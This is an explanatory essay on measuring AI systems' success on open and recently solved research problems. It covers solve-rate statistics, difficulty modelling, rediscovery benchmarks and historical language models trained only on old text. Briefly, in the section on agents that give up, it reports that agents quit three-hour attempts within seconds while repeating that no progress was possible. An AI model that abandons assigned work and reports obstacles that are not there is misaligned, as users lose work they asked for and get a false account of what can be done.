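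Hard problems also slow the growth of the average solve rate. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied small language models that had tried 128 competition mathematics problems many times. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems improved much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny chances of success remained unsolved. For example, if the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). That share falls to 10% after 9 attempts, but reaches 1% only after 99.

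A bigger budget for a single attempt can have a similar effect, because the model can abandon one approach and try another. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro five Erdős problems in Lean. Single long attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, failures included. Doing at least as well with groups of three attempts cost $202. Every system in the comparison had solved these five problems at least once, so the 82.5% rate doesn't show how often a model would solve open problems in general. The paper's system settled eight of 236 statements listed as open, or 3.4%.

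The software around the model can matter even more. With Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 limit, Moalla and colleagues solved 69 of 100 competition problems using their own harness and 18 using another. On six Erdős problems, a single attempt with detailed prompts, which told the model not to give up just because a problem was open, did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. A higher score is therefore evidence of a better model only if the budget, number of attempts and software stayed the same.

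### Forecasting what more attempts would find

Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that predicting the results of 1,000 attempts from a handful generally requires an extra assumption. Results from n attempts per problem reveal the averages of pᵢ, pᵢ² and so on up to pᵢⁿ, but nothing more about how the chances vary. For example, the three invented sets look identical after one attempt per problem (n = 1) but completely different after 100. Making more attempts on each problem helps, but testing more problems of the same kind doesn't.

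They also give a simple bound. If a and b are the ends of the exact interval for the share unsolved after n attempts, the share unsolved after k attempts lies between a^(k/n) and b. For GPT-6 Astra's main run, a is 89.8% and b is 99.6%. After ten attempts per conjecture, the unsolved share could be anywhere from 34% to 99.6%, which means a solve rate between 0.4% and 66%. Even this wide range depends on treating the 68 conjectures as a random sample.

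The range can narrow quickly with more attempts per problem. Singh and Singh used public data in which Llama-3-70B, an older model, had tried each of 128 competition problems 10,000 times. Based on the pattern of results from 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be between 0.003% and 7.6%. With 64 attempts, the range was 3.1% to 3.2%, and the measured share was 3.1%.

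To get a single forecast, a statistician has to assume a shape for the distribution of the pᵢ. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. They choose the values that best explain the observed successes and failures, and they spend more attempts on the hard problems, which largely determine the long-run result. The share unsolved after k attempts is then, in a form that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) also derives,

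B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. With α = 0.1 and β = 3.2, for example, a model solves 3% of the problems in one attempt, 14% in ten and 30% in 100. If every problem had the same 3% chance, the last two figures would be 26% and 95%.

The same assumption gives an estimate for a problem that nobody has solved. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits one beta distribution to 57 problems and then updates it separately for each problem. After m failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α / (α + β + m). With the values above, this chance falls from 3.0% before any attempts to 1.6% after three failures and 0.3% after 30.

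Kazdan and colleagues found their forecasts more accurate than those of earlier methods, which fitted a curve to the average solve rate. But when Singh and Singh applied the beta assumption to a set of 127 school mathematics problems, it understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. The model solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time, a pattern that a smooth curve can't capture.

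Open problems raise two further difficulties. The method assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from their earlier failures. It also assumes that every problem has some chance of being solved, so its forecast eventually approaches 100% even if 40% of the set is unsolvable.

### Difficulty worked out from results

In the Rasch model, P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))), so each extra unit of θ − b, ability minus difficulty, multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. An unbroken run of failures gives no finite best estimate of b, but it does rule out low values. A difficulty is too low if it would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. For a solver of known ability θ, this gives a lower bound:

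| Failed attempts | Highest plausible chance per attempt | Lower bound on b |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | θ − 0.5 |
| 10 | 26% | θ + 1.1 |
| 100 | 3% | θ + 3.5 |

Three failures don't show that the problem is harder than the solver's ability. Beyond 100 failures, each tenfold increase raises the lower bound on difficulty by only about 2.3, and no number of failures gives an upper bound.

*Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (Wright, 1998) describes ways to give a finite difficulty to items that everyone fails, for example by pretending that solvers scored half a point. These methods all rest on the assumption that test items are chosen to suit the people taking the test, so an item that everyone fails is probably only slightly too hard. That is reasonable for a school exam but not for a list of open problems, some of which may remain unsolved for a century.

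The time people need to solve a problem can also help to estimate its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes a model that combines this time with AI systems' results on the same task. No one has solved an open problem, so evaluators can only guess how long it would take people.

The main run on Bloom's list contains too little information to fit the Rasch model. Four of the five systems solved nothing, so the results set no lower limit on their abilities. The fifth, GPT-6 Astra, has only one success or one failure on each conjecture, so no finite difficulty fits either. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) needed solvers with a wide range of abilities to estimate difficulties on ordinary benchmarks, and used 12 models of very different sizes for most of those benchmarks.

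They also prove that if a test has no items within some range of difficulty, a model can improve greatly within that range without changing its score, however often it retakes the test. This may be why several strong models all score zero on Bloom's list. Adding easier open problems would help distinguish the models.

Difficulties from separate tests aren't comparable either. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that predictions depend only on ability minus difficulty (θ − b), so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged. To put two lists of problems on one scale, testers need some of the same systems to try both lists and to have successes and failures on each.

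### When the easy problems have gone

Solvers tend to solve the easier problems first, so the remaining ones are harder on average. In the invented set with two problems at 40% and eight at 2.5%, the model's average chance of solving a problem starts at 10% per attempt. If solved problems are retired, about seven remain after five rounds, and the average chance on them is 3.3%, although the model hasn't changed.

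Suppose a new model is twice as likely to solve each problem. It would score about 6.6% on the remaining problems and look worse than the old model, which scored 10% on the full set. Epoch AI retires solved problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems, so it does not report percentage scores. Removing solved problems also increases the share that are unsolvable. If 10 of 50 problems are unsolvable, their share rises from 20% to 33% once 20 others have been solved and removed.

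Epoch AI plans to drop the conjectures on Bloom's list that were solved before the newest model's training cutoff. This prevents contamination but is unfair to older models, because it removes any conjecture they solved whose solution came out before that cutoff. For example, GPT-6 Astra's recorded score on the 51 conjectures still unsolved in late October is zero by construction. Giving the older models new attempts at the remaining conjectures would be fairer, but they would still be tested only on conjectures they had already failed to solve.

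Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, lets evaluators keep the unsolved problems in the calculation. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, researchers know only that the survival time is longer than the time observed. Statisticians call such an observation censored. An unsolved problem is similar because its solution, if it has one, will take more effort than has been spent so far. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) treats repeated attempts in much this way, interpreting 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k as the chance that a problem needs at most k attempts.

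The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies together a factor of

1 − (problems solved) / (problems still under observation)

for each time at which somebody solves a problem. Suppose a list has ten problems. Someone solves one in the first month, the testers withdraw two in the second because of faulty verifiers, and someone solves another in the third. The estimated share still unsolved is (1 − 1/10) × (1 − 1/7) = 77%, so the share solved is 23%. Ignoring the withdrawals would give 2 of 10, or 20%, and leaving the withdrawn problems out entirely would give 2 of 8, or 25%.

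The "time" can also be measured in money spent. In GPT-6 Astra's main run, the solved share reached 1.5% at $218, 2.9% at $247 and 4.4% at $405, then stayed there until attempts began to run out of money at $545. This curve includes the third solution, which the official score had to drop, and shows its cost. *OEIS Open* plots similar curves but warns that the results for smaller budgets are approximate, because the models were told their budget and may have adjusted their spending to it.

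Averages over solved problems alone can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts on *OEIS Open* cost $10 on average, but even Claude Fable 5, with a budget of $200 per conjecture, solved fewer than half of its sample. Solving half of that sample would therefore require more than $200 per conjecture, but how much more is unknown.

Survival analysis assumes that problems don't leave the study for reasons connected with their difficulty. If testers withdraw a problem because it now looks too easy, the estimate will be wrong. The method also can't distinguish a problem that will take a very long time to solve from one that has no solution.

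### What a report should disclose

A reader needs the following to interpret a solve rate on open problems:

- **The list.** Who chose the problems, how and when, which are closely related, and whether they are a random sample of anything.
- **Every attempt.** The result, cost and working time of each one, and whether it ended in a solution, at the budget limit or in a technical failure. Private trials count too.
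- **The conditions.** The model version, training cutoff, prompts, tools and budget, what the model knew about its budget, and whether later attempts could use earlier ones.
- **The rule for success.** Separate counts of full solutions, partial results and solutions already in the literature.
- **Unsolvable problems.** An estimate of their share, with the score both before and after the correction.
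- **The uncertainty.** An exact or Wilson interval, with a statement of which larger set of problems it applies to, if any.
- **Forecasts.** Any prediction for more attempts, kept apart from measured results and given with its assumptions, as Singh and Singh recommend.
- **Changes to the list.** The date and reason for each removal, with older models' results on every problem.

The record of every attempt is the most valuable item, because other researchers can use it to recalculate the score under different rules.

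## Can models rediscover recent results they have not seen?

When an AI system fails on an open problem, the reason may be that the problem has no solution. A retrospective discovery test removes this doubt by using a result that the testers know but the model, if all goes well, does not. The testers take three steps:

1. They choose a result that became public after the model's training cutoff.
2. They give the model the question, or the earlier work that led to the result, but nothing published later.
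3. They compare the model's response with the known result, or check it in another way, for example in Lean.

Researchers tested programs by rediscovery long before language models existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, a program that looked for constant ratios, products and differences in numerical data and recovered forms of well-known scientific laws. BACON could not have learned those laws from text, but a language model may have been trained on anything published before its cutoff, so rediscovery tests now have to take publication dates into account.

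### What hindsight gives away

A known result also gives testers something to grade against, but it means they choose the questions with hindsight. They pick questions that turned out to be worth asking, and may word them in a way that points to the answer. Recently answered questions also tend to be easier than those still open. Suppose a list of 1,000 open problems has 100 easy ones, each with a 20% chance of being solved within a year, and 900 hard ones, each with a 1% chance. After a year, people will have solved about 20 easy problems and 9 hard ones. Easy problems made up 10% of the original list but make up 69% of the solved ones, so a model's score on the solved problems would overstate what it could do on the whole list.

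### OpenFrontiers

In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected 200 mathematics problems. Of these, 110 had been solved after remaining open until 2026, and 90 were still open. Each of the 110 had to be a public question before anyone solved it, and the solution had to settle exactly that question. For 85, the team checked a complete Lean proof or recomputed an explicit object such as a counterexample. Another 21 solutions had outside support, such as publication, and the remaining four still needed checking.

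To avoid giving away the answers, the team also rewrote comments in 47 files that hinted at a solution, for example by turning titles that stated a result into questions. They ran Lean's automatic proof tools on all 200 statements to make sure none was trivial. AI agents reviewed the statements, so some translation errors may remain.

A script then selected 50 problems, 40 solved and 10 open, mainly for their importance and the reliability of their statements and solutions. Seven models tried them: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and four models that anyone can download. For each problem, a model had one attempt of up to three hours under each of three conditions:

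- closed-book, with no access to outside documents
- frozen retrieval, with access to preprints, Wikipedia and a few other sources as they stood before 6 January 2026, when none of the solutions was public
- live web, with access to everything online, including the solutions

A solution counted only if it was a Lean proof that two separate checkers accepted. Yao and colleagues ran the whole test in two ways. In the ordinary runs, an attempt ended when the agent stopped working. In the continued runs, the software kept restarting the agent with a message about the time remaining, until the agent had a promising proof, ran out of time or got stuck. The table gives the number solved out of 40, except in the last column, which leaves out problems whose solutions the model might have seen.

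| Model | Closed-book, ordinary | Closed-book, continued | Frozen retrieval, continued | Live web, continued | Closed-book, continued, after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 7 | 5 | 27 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 3 of 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 3 of 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 2 of 15 |
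| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 19 |

Closed-book scores ranged from 0 to 7, and live-web scores went up to 27. Almost all of the difference came from looking up the answer. Across both kinds of run, the models solved 181 problems with live web access, and in 167 of these the agent first opened a page with a published solution. On Erdős problem 152, for example, all 28 attempts without live access failed. With live access, 11 of 14 attempts succeeded, each after the agent opened the problem's web page or its discussion thread, which links to a proof in Lean. Access to the older literature in the frozen condition made no consistent difference.

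The successes without live access were also concentrated on a few problems. Three of the 40 problems, all of which people had solved with short constructions, account for 44 of the 53 successes in the closed-book and frozen conditions. On the other 37 problems, the models succeeded in 9 of 1,036 attempts. They solved only one of the 21 problems with the highest importance rating, and succeeded on it only once.

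These scores measure what seven particular models could do in three hours. The 40 problems include conjectures 1 and 571 from Bloom's list, each of which took GPT-6 Astra more than a day. GPT-6 Astra was not one of the seven, and even it would probably have run out of time on these two.

No model solved any of the ten open problems without a published solution. In three of the live-web runs, the checkers did accept a proof of a problem listed as open, apparently because someone had since solved it.

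### When the developer's own AI solved the problem

The published solutions to 55 of the 110 solved problems credit an AI system with the key mathematics, and 46 of them credit an OpenAI system. A newer model from the same company may have learned from that work even if its official training cutoff came before publication. Yao and colleagues therefore exclude from each model's evaluation every problem that its developer's AI had solved. They also exclude problems whose solutions were public by the model's cutoff, or by its release date if the developer gives no cutoff.

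This leaves 30 of the 40 problems for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 15 for each OpenAI model. Only five remain for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which came out in September 2026, after most of the solutions.

The exclusions are sensible, but they change the mix of problems. GPT-6.1 Sol's closed-book score rises from 7 of 40 (18%) to 4 of 15 (27%). The three easy problems probably explain much of this. They stay in because people solved them, and their share of the problems used to score the OpenAI models rises from 8% to 20%. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 3 of the 25 excluded problems (12%). This gives no sign that it was reproducing solutions from its training, though those problems may be harder.

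The remaining samples are too small to rank the models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4 of 15 (exact 95% interval 8% to 55%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 3 of 30 (2% to 27%), on different sets of problems.

### Agents that give up

In the ordinary runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two OpenAI models usually stopped within minutes, although they had three hours. Claude's median closed-book attempt lasted about 20 seconds. Restarting the agents raised Claude's closed-book score from 0 to 4 and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 2 to 7. Even with restarts, 41 of Claude's 50 attempts ended because the agent stopped using its tools, typically while repeating that no progress was possible.

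The ordinary scores therefore partly measure how soon an agent gives up. Persistence is also less risky in this test than in research, because 40 of the 50 problems have known solutions. A researcher working on an open problem has to decide when to stop without knowing whether a solution exists.

### Guessing the next paper

Outside mathematics, there is often no precise statement to prove. Testers can instead give a model some earlier papers and ask what idea came next. He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GIANTS*, built such a test from 17,839 papers in eight fields, including physics, economics and biology:

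1. A language model reads a paper and picks two earlier papers whose ideas it combines.
2. A language model summarizes each of the earlier papers.
3. The model being tested reads the two summaries and proposes a new insight.
4. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, scores the proposal from 1 to 10 for its similarity to the later paper's main idea.

The small open model Qwen3-4B scored 4.75 on average on 7,504 papers dated after July 2023, which roughly means it got the topic right but not the central contribution. The much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. He-Yueya and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on 10,335 earlier examples, rewarding it for similarity to the published insight. The resulting model, GIANTS-4B, scored about 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro.

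Copying the style of the reference answers probably doesn't explain all of that improvement. A version trained to imitate those answers directly would have learned their style too, but it improved only slightly. Two human raters also found GIANTS-4B's proposals closer to the published ideas than the original model's.

The July 2023 cutoff doesn't guarantee that the test papers were new to the models. It separates the examples used for the extra training from those used for testing, but the original training of Qwen3-4B and the Gemini models may have included many of the test papers. A model trained only on text from before the test period would avoid this problem. The team also dated papers by their latest update, so a paper first posted in 2022 and revised in 2024 would count as new.

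The two earlier papers are chosen with hindsight. He-Yueya and colleagues illustrate their method with AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go by combining deep neural networks with learning from self-play. Someone given a paper on each technique would find it fairly obvious to combine them. But a researcher starting from 1,000 papers would have 499,500 pairs to choose from, and the team deliberately leaves choosing the pair out of its method.

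In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) give the model less information about the answer. They supply all of a paper's references except those published on or after its own date, and ask for five distinct hypotheses. The references are still a strong hint, because the paper's authors compiled them after they had the idea. Across 643 papers, judges decided that between 3.4% and 15.0% of a model's hypotheses matched the paper's real idea, depending on the model and the field.

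In a combined system, four models criticized one another's hypotheses and a tournament chose the best five of 20. On average, 36% of the chosen hypotheses matched the paper. The rate was 31% on the 236 papers that became public after every model's cutoff, so memory of the papers can't explain most of the system's success. But for an average of about 1.8 of the five hypotheses to match each paper, either the judges accepted loose matches or several of the five were variants of one idea. The judges also disagreed considerably, with the Claude and GPT models accepting more matches than Kimi and GLM.

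### Following a paper's path

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into interactive exercises in which an agent learns from several experiments before reaching a conclusion, as scientists usually do. The agent sees the paper's general topic and proposes a subtopic. If a numerical measure of text similarity places the proposal close enough to one of the paper's own subtopics, the agent designs a study and then sees the paper's reported result. Otherwise the software rejects the proposal and gives a hint. The fourth hint states the expected step outright.

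Agents covered only 26% to 35% of the papers' subtopics. The hints eventually reveal every step, so an agent that kept going should reach every subtopic. The agents therefore probably drew their conclusions too soon, much as the agents in OpenFrontiers stopped early. A language model judged how many of each paper's findings the agent's conclusions recovered, and the score also depended on whether the agent had seen the supporting results. GPT-5 had the best score, 0.295.

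Cui also compared papers published before and after each model's training cutoff. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the later papers, which Cui takes as a sign that apparent research skill comes partly from memory. That is plausible, but splitting 30 papers leaves few in each group, and the later papers may have been harder. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which also tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, compared tasks of similar difficulty and found no consistent advantage for papers from before the cutoff, though its groups were also small.

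### Letting the system ask the question

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) removes more of the testers' hindsight by having the system choose the question. The system reads papers from before a cutoff date about the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system, then writes research questions that nobody may change. Software finds the eight later abstracts most similar to each question. GPT-4.1 judges whether these answered the question, made partial progress on it, raised it independently or ignored it, and also whether they refuted the assumption behind it. Mao counts a refutation as a success because the question had pointed to a mistake in the literature.

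In a first trial with ten questions and a cutoff at the end of 2020, later papers answered two questions, made progress on seven and independently raised the tenth. One of the two answered questions was whether the surprisingly low amount of water reported for the planet HD 209458 b was real or came from the method of analysis. Three later studies found that it came from the method.

Hindsight may have helped here as well. The system originally worded the question as if the low figure were correct. People who knew the later literature reworded it before it was frozen, and the result could count as a refutation only under the new wording.

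The main experiment compared four ways of generating questions. In the first, GPT-4.1 read a sample of abstracts and proposed questions. In the second, a simple program found pairs of abstracts that disagreed about the same object, for example whether it contains a certain molecule, and GPT-4.1 turned each disagreement into a question. The third used the same program but wrote the questions with a fixed template instead of a language model. The fourth took randomly chosen papers and asked whether their main results would hold up. Mao tested 125 questions of each kind with the 2020 cutoff, then about 50 of each kind at four different cutoffs.

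| Source of questions | Answered, 125 questions | Assumption refuted, 125 questions | Answered, 2010 cutoff | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 15% | 0% | 22% | 12% | 10% | 16% |
| Disagreements, worded by GPT-4.1 | 39% | 13% | 31% | 26% | 34% | 32% |
| Disagreements, fixed template | 25% | 2% | 10% | 6% | 16% | 4% |
| Random papers | 11% | 0% | 12% | 6% | 4% | 6% |

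GPT-4.1's training data ends in June 2024, so it may include the papers that answered questions from the first three cutoffs, but not those that answered questions from the last cutoff, in 2024. If memory had helped the model much, its results should have fallen at the 2024 cutoff. When the model worked alone, papers answered 15% of its questions from the earlier cutoffs and 16% of those from the 2024 cutoff.

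One reason may be that GPT-4.1's questions were too general to benefit from remembered details. Only 5% named a specific object, compared with at least 95% of the questions based on disagreements between papers. Later papers touched on 96% of GPT-4.1's questions but seldom settled them. Mao concludes that most of the foresight came from the disagreements and that the language model mainly helped with the wording. This conclusion applies to one older model with one style of prompt, and Mao does not claim that language models can't find good questions themselves.

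The grading is the weakest part of the study. Two human graders independently labeled 90 questions and agreed on fewer than half. Cohen's kappa was 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Mao gave GPT-4.1 abstracts that belonged to a different question, it still reported relevant follow-up work for 20% of the questions, compared with 74% for the right abstracts. The percentages in the table therefore depend heavily on the grader. The comparisons between generators are more reliable, because when two other models acted as judges, some differences disappeared but none was reversed.

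Later attention is also an imperfect measure of a question's quality. One of the ten trial questions was about the planets of the star TRAPPIST-1 and needed data from the James Webb Space Telescope. If the telescope had been five years late, a good question would have counted as ignored.

Mao froze 200 new questions on 17 August 2026 and will grade the answers against papers published from 2027 to 2030, to avoid both memory and hindsight.

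### When the model finds something else

A model may propose a good idea that isn't the one people went on to publish. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) notes that tests of recovery and forecasting grade a model on its agreement with a single outcome. He-Yueya and colleagues describe the published insight as only one of many ideas that could have followed.

The penalty can be large. Suppose 20 equally good ideas follow from the same papers, and people published one of them. A researcher who proposes one of the 20 at random will match the published idea 5% of the time. A less original researcher who always proposes the most obvious next step could easily score higher. InquiTree is especially strict, because it rejects any experiment that doesn't resemble one in the paper, even a good one.

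In mathematics, a formal proof can be checked without comparing it to the published one, so OpenFrontiers accepts any valid proof of the target statement. A model still gets no credit for proving a different theorem, even one that may be more interesting.

In other fields, testers can compare an idea with many later papers instead of one. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) have a model propose five ideas in a branch of machine learning, then look for matches among all the papers on that topic from roughly the next four months, 313 on average. This gives credit for more kinds of discovery, but it also favors vague ideas, which match more papers. With the same prompting method, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had at least one match in 95% of the tests and GPT-4.1 in 76%. Li and colleagues found that Qwen's ideas were broader but couldn't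 tell how much of its lead came from that. The test can also miss a good idea if no matching paper appears within the four months.

*HindSight* (2026) allows 30 months for later papers to appear. However, the model is supposed to predict research from June 2023 onwards, and its training data runs to December 2023, so it may have been trained on some of that research.

Testers can also judge an idea by the evidence for it. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) gives points for confirming a claim on data not used to form it, and for adding something to the literature that existed before a fixed date. An unexpected discovery can score well, but only if suitable data exist, and someone still has to judge what counts as new.

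When similarity is the only available measure, a specific match with a result the model can't have seen is good evidence that it could have reached that result from the material supplied. A miss is much weaker evidence, because the model's idea may be as good as the published one. Comparisons between models have the same problem. GIANTS-4B's training rewarded it for resembling published work, so its higher score may mean that it is better at anticipating the usual next step. A model with better but less conventional ideas could rank below it, and testers would notice only if they asked experts to read the ideas that didn't match.

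## Could a model trained only on old text make a later breakthrough?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on what people knew in 1911, then testing whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis would consider a system that passed to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the full range of human mental abilities.

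If a system passed without hints and without any later text leaking into its training, this would show that a machine can get from an old theory to one that replaces its basic concepts without having read the new one. It would also refute the claim in *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026) that language models, though good at finding patterns and increasingly good at proofs, have no mechanism for inventing new explanations.

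If a model trained only on text up to 1911 derived general relativity, that would not show that it could do the same for other theories, or that it would have chosen to work on gravity. It would be little evidence that the model could make discoveries that need new experiments, because physicists already had the evidence Einstein used by 1911. It would not establish AGI either, since the model could still be bad at much of what people do.

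The number of attempts also matters. If a system proposed 10,000 theories and one was general relativity, the testers would recognize it at once, but a physicist in 1911 would not have known which to pick. The testers would need to choose among the theories using only methods available in 1911.

### What was left to do in 1911

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, lists Einstein's starting points as the constant speed of light, the theory of electromagnetism, the equivalence principle and an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Physicists had all of these by 1911, along with most of the mathematics:

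- In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, and found none. Hendrik Lorentz saved the ether by proposing that objects shrink as they move through it, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts. Einstein's special relativity did without the ether in 1905.
- Under special relativity no influence travels faster than light, but Newton's gravity acts instantly, so one of the two theories had to change.
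- In 1907 Einstein published the equivalence principle, which says that nobody in a small closed box can tell gravity from acceleration. In 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree).
- In 1908 Hermann Minkowski combined space and time into a single four-dimensional geometry.
- Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts.
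- Bernhard Riemann had described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had since worked out how to do calculus in them.

Three main steps remained:

1. Treat gravity as the curvature of space and time, which takes ten numbers at each point where Newton's theory needs one.
2. Recognize that Riemann's geometry is the right tool. Einstein learned it from 1912 with the help of a friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann.
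3. Find equations that connect the curvature to matter and energy, and that agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak.

The third step took about three years. Einstein and Grossmann published a set of equations in 1913, but they accounted for only 18 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds. Under the final equations of November 1915, the orbit turns on each lap by an extra angle (in radians) of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

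Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is the orbit's average radius (57.9 million km) and e measures how stretched the orbit is (0.206). The result is about 0.0000005 radians per lap, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 laps Mercury completes per century.

A physicist in 1911 could have used Mercury's orbit to choose among 10,000 theories, but some wrong theories also pass this check. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016 would account for the orbit. The motion of the Moon later ruled this out. The bending of starlight by the Sun is a useful second check, because general relativity predicts about 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Einstein predicted in 1911. A system that arrived at the smaller number would only have reproduced his earlier result.

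A 1911 cutoff also leaves one of the hardest steps in the training text. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) summarizes Zahavy's argument that Newton's physics faced no decisive crisis, so Einstein reached the equivalence principle by imagining what an observer in a falling elevator would experience, not by compressing data. But that principle had been in print since 1907, so a system with a 1911 cutoff could read it. Testing Zahavy's claim requires an earlier cutoff. The same paper contrasts relativity with Max Planck's work of 1900, which began from a prediction that experiments flatly contradicted. Planck's problem may be an easier target because the old theory had obviously failed.

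### Building a model that stops in 1913

A historical language model is one trained only on text from before a chosen date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built one called TypewriterLM in five steps:

1. They collected English texts dated from 1700 to 1913 and dropped badly scanned ones. This left 54 billion tokens, 97.7% of them from books in Harvard Library's collections.
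2. They removed later additions, such as library stamps, catalog numbers, web addresses and editors' credits.
3. They built the model's vocabulary of word fragments from the same texts, so that it contained no modern words.
4. They trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on the collection, going through it about 2.6 times.
5. They taught it to answer questions, using answers assembled from old documents. Apart from common words such as "the", an answer could contain only words from its source passage.

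The last step is unusual because developers normally teach a model to converse with examples written by people or by other models, which would bring in modern ideas. Luo and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to write questions for the first 1,000 answers, but people checked the questions for later knowledge.

They then tested for leaks with 2,344 historical events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries. The first check measures surprise. A language model gives every text a probability p, and the surprise is

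−log₂(p) / (length of the text in bytes)

TypewriterLM's average surprise was 1.24 bits per byte on descriptions of events up to 1913 and 1.60 on descriptions of later ones. At that difference, a 100-byte description of a later event is about 100 billion times less probable than one of an earlier event. Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed no such rise. This is good evidence that most later history is missing from TypewriterLM's training data, but an average can hide individual leaks.

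The second check measures recall. Luo and colleagues dropped events whose description included a year and events that a modern Gemini model didn't know, which left 1,744. They described each event to the model and asked what it was and when it happened. Under the strict rule, the answer had to give the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. Under the loose rule, the detail was enough. They gave the same test to four other historical models:

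| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Earlier events recalled (strict, loose) | Later events recalled (strict, loose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.0%, 0.5% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 0.2%, 1.2% | 0.0%, 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6%, 13.5% | 0.0%, 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2%, 20.3% | 0.1%, 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5%, 53.3% | 0.0%, 0.9% |

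The figures in the last column are low partly because the models have poor recall. TypewriterLM recalled one of 1,168 later events under the strict rule, but it also recalled only 6.2% of the events it should have been able to recall. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its training text described roughly 16 of the later events. A larger model trained on the same text would recall more of them.

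Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their sources. TypewriterLM learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789. The library's main date for a series can be the year the series began, so later volumes passed the date filter.

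This kind of error is especially dangerous for Hassabis's test because scientific journals are also series. A physics journal that began in 1880 could bring papers on general relativity from the 1920s into the training data. Anyone running the test would first need to check the model's knowledge of later physics, since a list of general historical events might not reveal such a leak.

### Too little text, and in the wrong language

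The largest model in the table is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which was far weaker than today's leading models.

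Much of the surviving text is also badly transcribed. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on standard machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text. Even without AI transcription, talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

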